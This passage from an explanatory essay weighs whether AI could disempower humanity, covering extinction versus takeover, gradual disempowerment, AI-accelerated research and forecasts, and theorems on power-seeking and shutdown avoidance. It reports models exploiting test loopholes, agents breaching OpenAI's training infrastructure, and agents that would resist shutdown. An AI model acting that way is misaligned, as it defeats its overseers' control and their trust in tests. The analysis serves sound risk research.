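A system that lacked even one of these would fail. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create one with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

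So RAND set out to defend something close to an impossibility claim but concluded only that causing extinction would be "very hard". Even three negative verdicts would not have proved the hypothesis, because it covers every scenario that anyone could describe. In *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) complained, among other things, that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to these three methods. A commenter replied that the Observatory should then have described another method. That would be a fair demand if the Observatory were trying to prove that AI can cause extinction, but anyone who claims that it can't has to deal with the methods that nobody has described.

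RAND's requirement of a deliberate objective also applies only to the scenarios the team studied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose informal writings began the post-2000 discussion of existential risk from AI, imagines a system that is indifferent to people but uses the atoms in their bodies for something else, killing everyone as a side effect. His scenario shows that an AI system might cause extinction without aiming to. As Bales notes, though, it depends on an extremely ambitious goal and other disputed assumptions, so it hasn't been demonstrated that extinction could happen this way.

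### Killing everyone and controlling everyone

The world's large population is a strong protection against extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts extinction must describe a disaster and also explain why nobody could stop it and why no group anywhere could survive it and adapt.

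Disempowerment requires none of that, because humanity could lose power without anyone dying. After Europeans reached the Americas, epidemics killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. Indigenous peoples were resilient enough to survive, and millions of their descendants are alive today, but colonists and the states they founded still took control of both continents.

A conqueror may need to kill very few people. The Existential Risk Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, before the country surrendered. This count leaves out the soldiers who died in the preceding days of fighting, but even a toll ten times higher would be close to 0.1% of the population. However, the attacker was a much larger state with a human army.

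The commenter who wanted another method also accused the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had chosen to study only extinction. This is a fair defence of RAND, but the Observatory's point is still a good reply to anyone who cites RAND's findings as evidence against takeover. The Observatory adds that an AI system that had already gained control could cause extinction at any later time and by any means.

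In one respect, though, disempowerment is harder to establish than extinction, because people who lose control may get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of control as permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic means of recovering it. The Dutch recovered their independence after five years because there were armies elsewhere that Germany had not defeated. If AI systems controlled the whole world, there would be no outside help, but the systems might break down, come into conflict with one another or change their policy. A sceptic could therefore accept that AI might seize control but argue that people would always win it back eventually. That claim covers all future centuries, and the size of the human population is nowhere near enough to prove it.

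### Does AI need people too much to overthrow them?

For now, the best protection against extermination by AI may be that AI depends on people. According to The Sociable, RAND's team argued that a pandemic that killed enough people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure AI relies on. A system that exterminated its maintainers while it still needed them would therefore defeat most goals it might have.

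AI systems' need for human labour is much weaker protection against being controlled. Slave owners held people in slavery because they needed their work. In Butler's letter of 1863, the machines keep humans for the same reason. In Bales's Goldilocks zone, too, AI systems have a motive to control human labour only while they still need it. People whose work is needed can bargain by refusing to do it, but only if enough of them refuse together, because a system with money could hire those who were willing.

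Machines' dependence on people might also end, once machines can run power stations, make computer chips and repair each other without help. That may take a long time, since it requires capable robots as well as capable software. But people already do all these jobs with ordinary bodies and tools, and no known law of nature prevents machines from doing them too. Anyone who cites this dependence to rule out takeover forever has to argue that machines will never be able to replace human workers, which means returning to the impossibility arguments that failed earlier.

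### Disempowerment without a takeover

The end of this dependence could disempower people even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly, and give two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, so they can't neglect people entirely. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.

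People could lose influence over the economy without anyone intending it. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, people will have much less to spend unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Companies that insist on human decisions will also lose business to companies that let faster AI systems decide.

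Governments face similar pressures. A ruler needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can delay carrying out orders. A state with autonomous weapons and an automated bureaucracy would have less to fear from disobedience. If it taxed AI companies instead of workers, it would also have less reason to keep its citizens educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their people. Norway is an exception, though it was a democracy long before it found oil.

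Culture is the third system they examine. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea can survive without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to make up for everyone else's lost wages would replace one problem with another, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Economic power can also buy political influence, which can bring more economic power, so parts of society may fail to keep each other in check.

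They describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Extinction is a serious possibility only in the severe case, but the milder one would also be disempowerment if it were permanent.

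Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another gradual route. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover ruins humanity's prospects, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, cyberattacks hit power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. She compares the process to climate change, where no single emission matters much. Her scenario ends in collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues' could end with a stable and productive economy that people don't control.

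Both routes drop some of the premises that a sudden takeover requires, but they add others:

| Premise | Sudden takeover | Gradual replacement of people | Accumulating disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI systems have goals that conflict with human interests | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| AI systems seek power over people | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| AI replaces people in nearly all important roles | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
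| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Problems in different parts of society make each other worse | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| People cannot reverse the result | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Objections to the idea that AI systems will want power or conspire to get it therefore do not rule out the gradual routes, which could unfold even if every system did exactly what its user asked. These routes make one item on Bales's list much more important: that people will voluntarily hand a great deal of power to AI. Needing fewer assumptions about machines does not make the conclusion more probable overall, because the assumptions about society could be false.

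### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In these accounts, he says, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people would in fact interpret what was happening, argue about it and organise. He borrows a metaphor from the historian of technology Alex Roland, that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

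This is partly unfair to the writers he criticizes. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, that countries that held back would fall behind others, and that a state equipped with AI might be able to stop protests before they began.

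Neither account really explains why resistance should *always* lose. Kulveit and colleagues say that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually give way to those who don't. But governments have sometimes restrained competition when it did enough harm, as when they banned child labour. The best reply is that opposition would have to succeed fairly early, because workers who threaten to strike have leverage while their employer needs them and almost none after AI has replaced them. That early, the economy might be growing quickly and most people might see little to oppose. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think it is still possible to intervene.

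Jedlička concludes that the future could unfold in more ways than the gradual accounts allow, including through reversals and sudden breaks, and that some of these paths involve serious conflict. He does not say that resistance would certainly succeed. If he is right, gradual disempowerment is less likely than a simple extrapolation would suggest, but still possible.

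## Is the danger too far off to matter?

A person can accept that AI might one day disempower humanity and still see no reason to think about it now, because the danger seems too far off. "It's too far off" can be a forecast that nobody will build AI with the necessary abilities for decades, or that businesses and governments will take decades to adopt such AI even if it exists fairly soon. People often also mean it as advice to ignore the danger for now. Either forecast could be right and this advice still wrong, because whether we can afford to wait also depends on how long it takes to prepare.

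### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars, and if a colony there ever became crowded, it would presumably happen slowly, leaving the colonists plenty of time to respond.

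Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would suggest waiting 49 years to act. Russell also disputed Ng's comparison with Mars. Since companies are spending enormous sums to create very capable AI, he thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

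The two comparisons differ in how much warning people get. Crowding builds up gradually, but a lack of air kills the first arrivals. Ng's advice therefore works only if people will have enough time to prepare after the danger becomes obvious. If dangerous AI is 30 years away and preparing for it takes 10 years, people can safely ignore it for another 20, but if preparing takes 40 years, they are already 10 years late.

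A reasonable argument for waiting is that people who start early may work on the wrong thing. Someone who set out in 1990 to make chatbots safe would not have known that developers would build them by training huge neural networks on text from the internet. Safety research is also easier when there are real systems to test. But this argument applies mainly to technical work. International agreements can be slow even when the technology already exists. Countries began signing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs.

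The argument for waiting is also weaker than it was in 2015, because researchers now have capable systems to study. Their safety work is unfinished. OpenAI, which is trying to automate its own research, wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities.

### The case for slow change

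Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" doesn't mean it is unimportant. They argue that both optimists and pessimists tend to treat AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent, and they reject that view.

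They argue that a new method changes little until somebody turns it into a useful product, and that the product changes little until people reorganise their work around it. Both steps take time, however quickly the methods improve. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, because the large benefits came only when they redesigned factories built around a central steam engine.

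Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Experiences like this give hospitals good reason to distrust test scores, and they need time for trials to learn how a system performs on real patients.

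Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people tend to take seriously either the technology or the obstacles to its use, but rarely both. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's harshest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to limit AI to fit them.

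Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they still think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results.

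Kapoor and colleagues would like to reduce some of the obstacles. They agree that clinical trials, which take years, may limit the medical benefits of AI more than drug discovery does, but they then ask how to make the trials faster. If societies succeed at this kind of reform, AI will spread faster than electricity did, so the history of older technologies is only a rough guide.

Slow adoption protects against some routes to disempowerment more than others. It is a strong objection to the claim that people will *soon* lose influence because AI has replaced them as workers, soldiers and officials, since that requires adoption almost everywhere. It matters less for a sudden takeover, which could begin with a system that only its developer uses. An AI company can give a new model access to its own computers long before any hospital buys it. Such a system would probably still have to act through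 power stations, factories and people it didn't control at the start, and slow automation would leave humans running more of the power stations and factories.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts of very rapid progress usually rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities about this. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible but not on when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased systems, but they also have a stake in believing that their work will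 succeed. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show what the whole field thinks.

More direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems' abilities. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

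The estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. On a simple reading, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

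Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help competitors. As Bot Mutiny also notes, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

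A doubling of the pace could lead to very different futures. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. As a simplified example, suppose that research now goes at twice the old pace, and that every advance worth one year of old-style progress doubles the pace again. The next such advance takes six months, the one after it three months, then six weeks, and there is no limit to the number of advances that fit into a single year. But if each advance also takes twice as much research as the last, every one of them takes six months. Research keeps speeding up, but advances come at a steady two a year, twice the old rate. The uncertainty about diminishing returns that weakened Chalmers's argument for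 superintelligence therefore applies here too.

The assessment gives some reason to expect further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this worrying, but reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, or that companies could stop.

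In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by its research staff. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the staff.

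OpenAI acknowledges that hours of work are a poor measure of research progress. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Figures the company released in November show that agents are much better at some research tasks than at others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

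Uneven ability matters because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI did three-quarters of the work instantly and people did the remaining quarter at their usual speed, research would go four times as fast, and making the AI faster would not help. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks.

The evidence from both companies therefore supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. But most of it comes from well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has made rapid progress, so it does not refute them. AI agents choosing good research questions would be a much stronger sign of recursive self-improvement, but the rejected papers suggest that agents did this kind of open-ended work badly.

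### What forecasters expect

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting contests). The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May and was the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most panellists would agree that AGI had arrived, rather than when it would arrive. Its definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must be able to outperform 90% of the human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

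| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year in which they agree, if they do | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year in which AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median expert thinks has an 80% chance. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' range is also wide. If AGI arrives before 2100, they put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, or about 20% and 60% overall. These overall figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

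For anyone deciding when to prepare, the early dates matter more than the median. If preparation takes 13 years, someone who starts today has about a one-in-five chance of finishing too late, based on the experts' figures, even though the median date is more than two decades away. So accepting these fairly long timelines isn't enough to justify doing nothing.

The survey does not show whether forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed since 2025, but it did repeat a different question from that summer, about how important AI will be by 2040. Answers are on a scale of up to 10 devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity scores 8 (a technology of the century) and agriculture scores 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the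 public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

Experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would score 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Many of them apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. Someone who expects AGI to arrive late may therefore still expect AI to have large effects before then.

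One of the panel's short-term forecasts was probably too low. METR measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert would take. When the survey opened, the longest at 80% success was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was only 18 minutes short of the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. But a system can be excellent at software and still fall far short of the best professionals in other occupations.

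Other forecasters have used the same measure to argue for much earlier dates. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, suggested a median of three years to AGI because the tasks were getting about ten times longer each year, though its author expected that growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their expected dates had become slightly earlier. By contrast, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. It also found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which appears in a summary such as "experts expect AGI in 2050".

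### Could today's systems escape human control?

More than 100 independent experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. The report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it, but that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It said that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI sped up AI research.

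That verdict applies to the systems available at the time. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, METR reported a result of just over three hours. Bengio and colleagues also warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Tests could therefore miss a dangerous ability before a model is released, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it once was.

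In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In the same month, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The agents had got past limits that the company meant to enforce, which is a failure of control. But OpenAI noticed and stopped them, so the episode was far from an irreversible loss of control.

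### What a short timeline adds

If AI able to take over arrives sooner, a takeover by any given date becomes more likely, as long as such AI has some chance of taking over. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2040 from 20% to 60%. If they think it would have a 5% chance of taking over by then, the probability of a takeover by 2040 rises from 1% to 3%. If they think it would have no chance, perhaps because it would never seek power or because people could always stop it, the probability stays at zero however soon it arrives.

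Timing has a less direct effect on the chance that a takeover *ever* happens. Someone might be sure that AI able to take over will exist by 2100, and give it a 5% chance of doing so whenever it arrives. Moving its arrival from 2060 to 2030 would then bring the danger forward by 30 years but leave the total at 5%. The total rises only if an early arrival makes the AI more dangerous or people less ready for it. For example, if three more decades of safety research would have cut the chance from 5% to 1%, arriving in 2030 instead of 2060 adds four percentage points.

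Recursive self-improvement could leave people less prepared, because AI systems might improve faster than people can learn to monitor them. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. But the early arrival of advanced AI could also have advantages, because systems in 2030 would probably have fewer robots and automated factories to use against people than systems in 2060, and would depend more on human workers. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly safety research and automation progress, and on whether the systems would try to gain power at all.

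## Would capable AI systems seek power by default?

An AI system able to take over might never try. A single conceivable power-seeking system is enough to show that takeover is possible, but anyone who argues that it is probable has to explain why real systems would seek power. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for achieving very different goals.

### Three versions of instrumental convergence

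Bostrom's 2012 definition of the thesis combines two claims. The first is that certain means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals. The second, which he presents as a consequence of the first, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. The philosopher David Thorstad separates the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) and adds a stronger one that he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs.

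| Version | What it claims | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Power would help with a wide range of goals | Many AI systems would have something to gain from power |
| Pursuit | A wide range of capable agents would try to gain some power | AI systems would often compete with people for money, computers or influence |
| Catastrophic pursuit | A wide range of capable agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently | Takeover is a likely result of building AI systems able to carry it out |

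An agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it, because doing so may require giving up something it values more. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. Even if an agent does pursue something useful, it won't necessarily do so in catastrophic ways, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

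The arguments for disempowerment depend to different degrees on the claim that capable AI systems would seek power. The argument for gradual disempowerment needs none of the three versions of this claim. An argument that takeover is nearly certain needs catastrophic pursuit to hold for almost every system that becomes capable enough. An argument that the risk is large enough to act on needs only some such system to have a fair chance of pursuing power that far. For example, one premise in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.

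### The informal case

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it. Bostrom's convergent means are staying in existence, keeping one's goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Bales and colleagues illustrate the last with a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs. A system with a goal also has a reason to stay in existence because, as Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A system that aims to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing that aim, because a later version of itself that didn't care about paperclips would make fewer of them.

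This reasoning assumes that other things are equal, and often they are not. Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or invent new technology would only delay the milk. The case for convergence is therefore strongest for large, open-ended goals, like the unlimited money-making that Bales described.

The case for some items on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and goal preservation, is weaker than for others. Bales and colleagues attribute to the legal scholar Peter Salib the objection that a system may have reason to avoid improving itself if it can't control what its improved successors will pursue. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. But neither objection refutes the argument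 that a system would seek to survive and acquire resources, and either pursuit could bring it into conflict with people.

### Intelligence and good values

The orthogonality thesis, also Bostrom's, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is right, a system could be very intelligent and still see nothing better to do than make paperclips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the thesis to the philosopher David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and can never produce one. On Hume's view, a system would use its intelligence to achieve its goals and would never conclude that they were pointless.

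The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept this if intelligence means only skill at finding means to ends. They argue that only a system with a richer kind of intelligence would threaten humanity, and that such a system would also reflect on its goals and revise any that were irrational or unethical. Bales and colleagues answer that people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. If humans can combine general intelligence with dangerous goals, it is hard to see why AI systems couldn't.

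The orthogonality thesis can also be stated too strongly. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a weak version, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in *some* environment, from a strong version, that it can exist in *every* environment. The paper offers counterexamples to the strong version, in which an advanced system's environment leads it to change its own goals. Arguments for AI takeover can rely on the weak version, provided that our world is one of the environments where dangerous pairings can exist.

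Even so, orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. It means that we can't rely on intelligence to produce good values, but it doesn't make bad values likely. Developers choose the data, rewards and tests, so a system's goals aren't random. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios such as the paperclip maker "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between what a system knows and what it values. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects a random goal because any goal is possible. But a link between knowledge and values would be reassuring only if it led towards values that are good for people.

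### A count of possible goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turn part of the informal case into a theorem. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A reward function lists the reward for each state and represents the agent's goal. They then ask how many reward functions would make a particular move the best one.

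Here is a simple example of the kind of choice they study. A robot can shut down, or it can keep running and then go to one of three rooms:

```
start ──┬── shut down ───── off
        │
        └── keep running ──┬── library
                           ├── workshop
                           └── garden
```

The robot stays forever in whichever final state it reaches, and it acts to maximise its long-run average reward. Suppose the four final states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. In six of the 24 possible orders, being off has the highest reward, so the robot does best by shutting down. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the highest reward, so the robot does best by staying on. Three-quarters of these reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown, although none was designed to make the robot value survival.

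The theorem generalises this method to any reward function, considering every version of it produced by shuffling which state gets which reward. If the final states that one choice leads to include a copy of those that another leads to, at least half of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more final states or are neutral. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the figure to at least three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in an environment that, like the robot's, has four states where the agent can stay. The proportion can be far higher when there are more states. In the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of situations, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

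Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and γ is a number below 1 that determines how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front turns a total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it is off, since it can only collect that state's reward. If it keeps running, its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

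More power in this sense is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of random goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

### From reward functions to trained systems

The theorem covers the reward functions that someone could write down, not how often developers will produce each one. Most arrangements of letters are gibberish, but most printed sentences are not, because people don't choose letters at random when they write. Similarly, a developer who wants the robot to shut down after finishing its work will look for one of the six reward functions that favour shutting down. If nine in ten training runs produce a robot that accepts shutdown, only one robot in ten will resist, even though three-quarters of the possible reward functions favour resistance.

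Turner and colleagues note that some of the shuffled versions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which may be hard. Their theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally and can observe everything relevant, but trained systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their situation. They write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The 2022 follow-up drops the assumption of optimality and covers many kinds of decision-maker, as long as changing a setting such as the reward could redirect them towards other goals. But its argument still relies on counting possible settings, and developers don't choose settings at random.

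Thorstad challenges the counting argument with an imagined place called Dreamland. Suppose the robot had a third option, to enter a network of 100 harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, and never leave. There would then be 104 final states, and Dreamland would contain the best one for about 96% of the shuffled reward functions. If the count predicts behaviour, people could make almost any AI system harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If it doesn't, presumably because a sensible agent would regard all 100 dreams as much the same, then the number of states under each option is a poor guide to what an agent will do, including whether the robot will resist shutdown.

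His other main objection is that the theorem leaves out how agents acquire their values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, for example. There are many terrible things he could do to her and only one helpful thing, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. But it isn't luck that he didn't become one, because people don't acquire their values by shuffling them. Predicting how AI systems will behave likewise requires knowing something about how training shapes their values.

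An AI system could also avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. For example, a robot that prefers going to the library to being turned off might go to the library and do nothing more. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

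### What would follow from random goals

Someone could reply that we understand training so poorly that we should treat a future system's goals as if they were random. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument and asks what we could predict about a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent whose desires were drawn at random from all possible desires.

In a single choice between two actions, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them brings it resources or keeps it alive. But Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions. First, the agent tends to choose actions that leave less to chance. A gamble averages over good and bad outcomes, so its value usually lies in the middle, while a certain outcome is more often the best option available, and more often the worst. Second, in many decisions the agent tends to preserve its own desires, as Bostrom predicted.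 Third, it tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait and choose from four others, it will wait 80% of the time, because the first prize has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite. The same reasoning would lead the robot to keep running three-quarters of the time, which matches the count of reward functions.

An agent biased towards having more choices may still risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, an agent with random desires will probably play. It is also unclear whether eliminating humanity would leave an agent with more choices. People might threaten its existence, but dealing with them also creates many decisions. Gallow concludes that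 the biases "at best weakly support" the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

His results are not entirely reassuring, though. He proves that an agent with random desires and three options has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one, which would be alarming if one of the three were seizing power. But this guaranteed minimum halves with each added option, falling to about 0.2% for ten, and an agent in the real world would have an enormous number of options. How likely a random agent is to seize power therefore depends on its other options as well as its desires.

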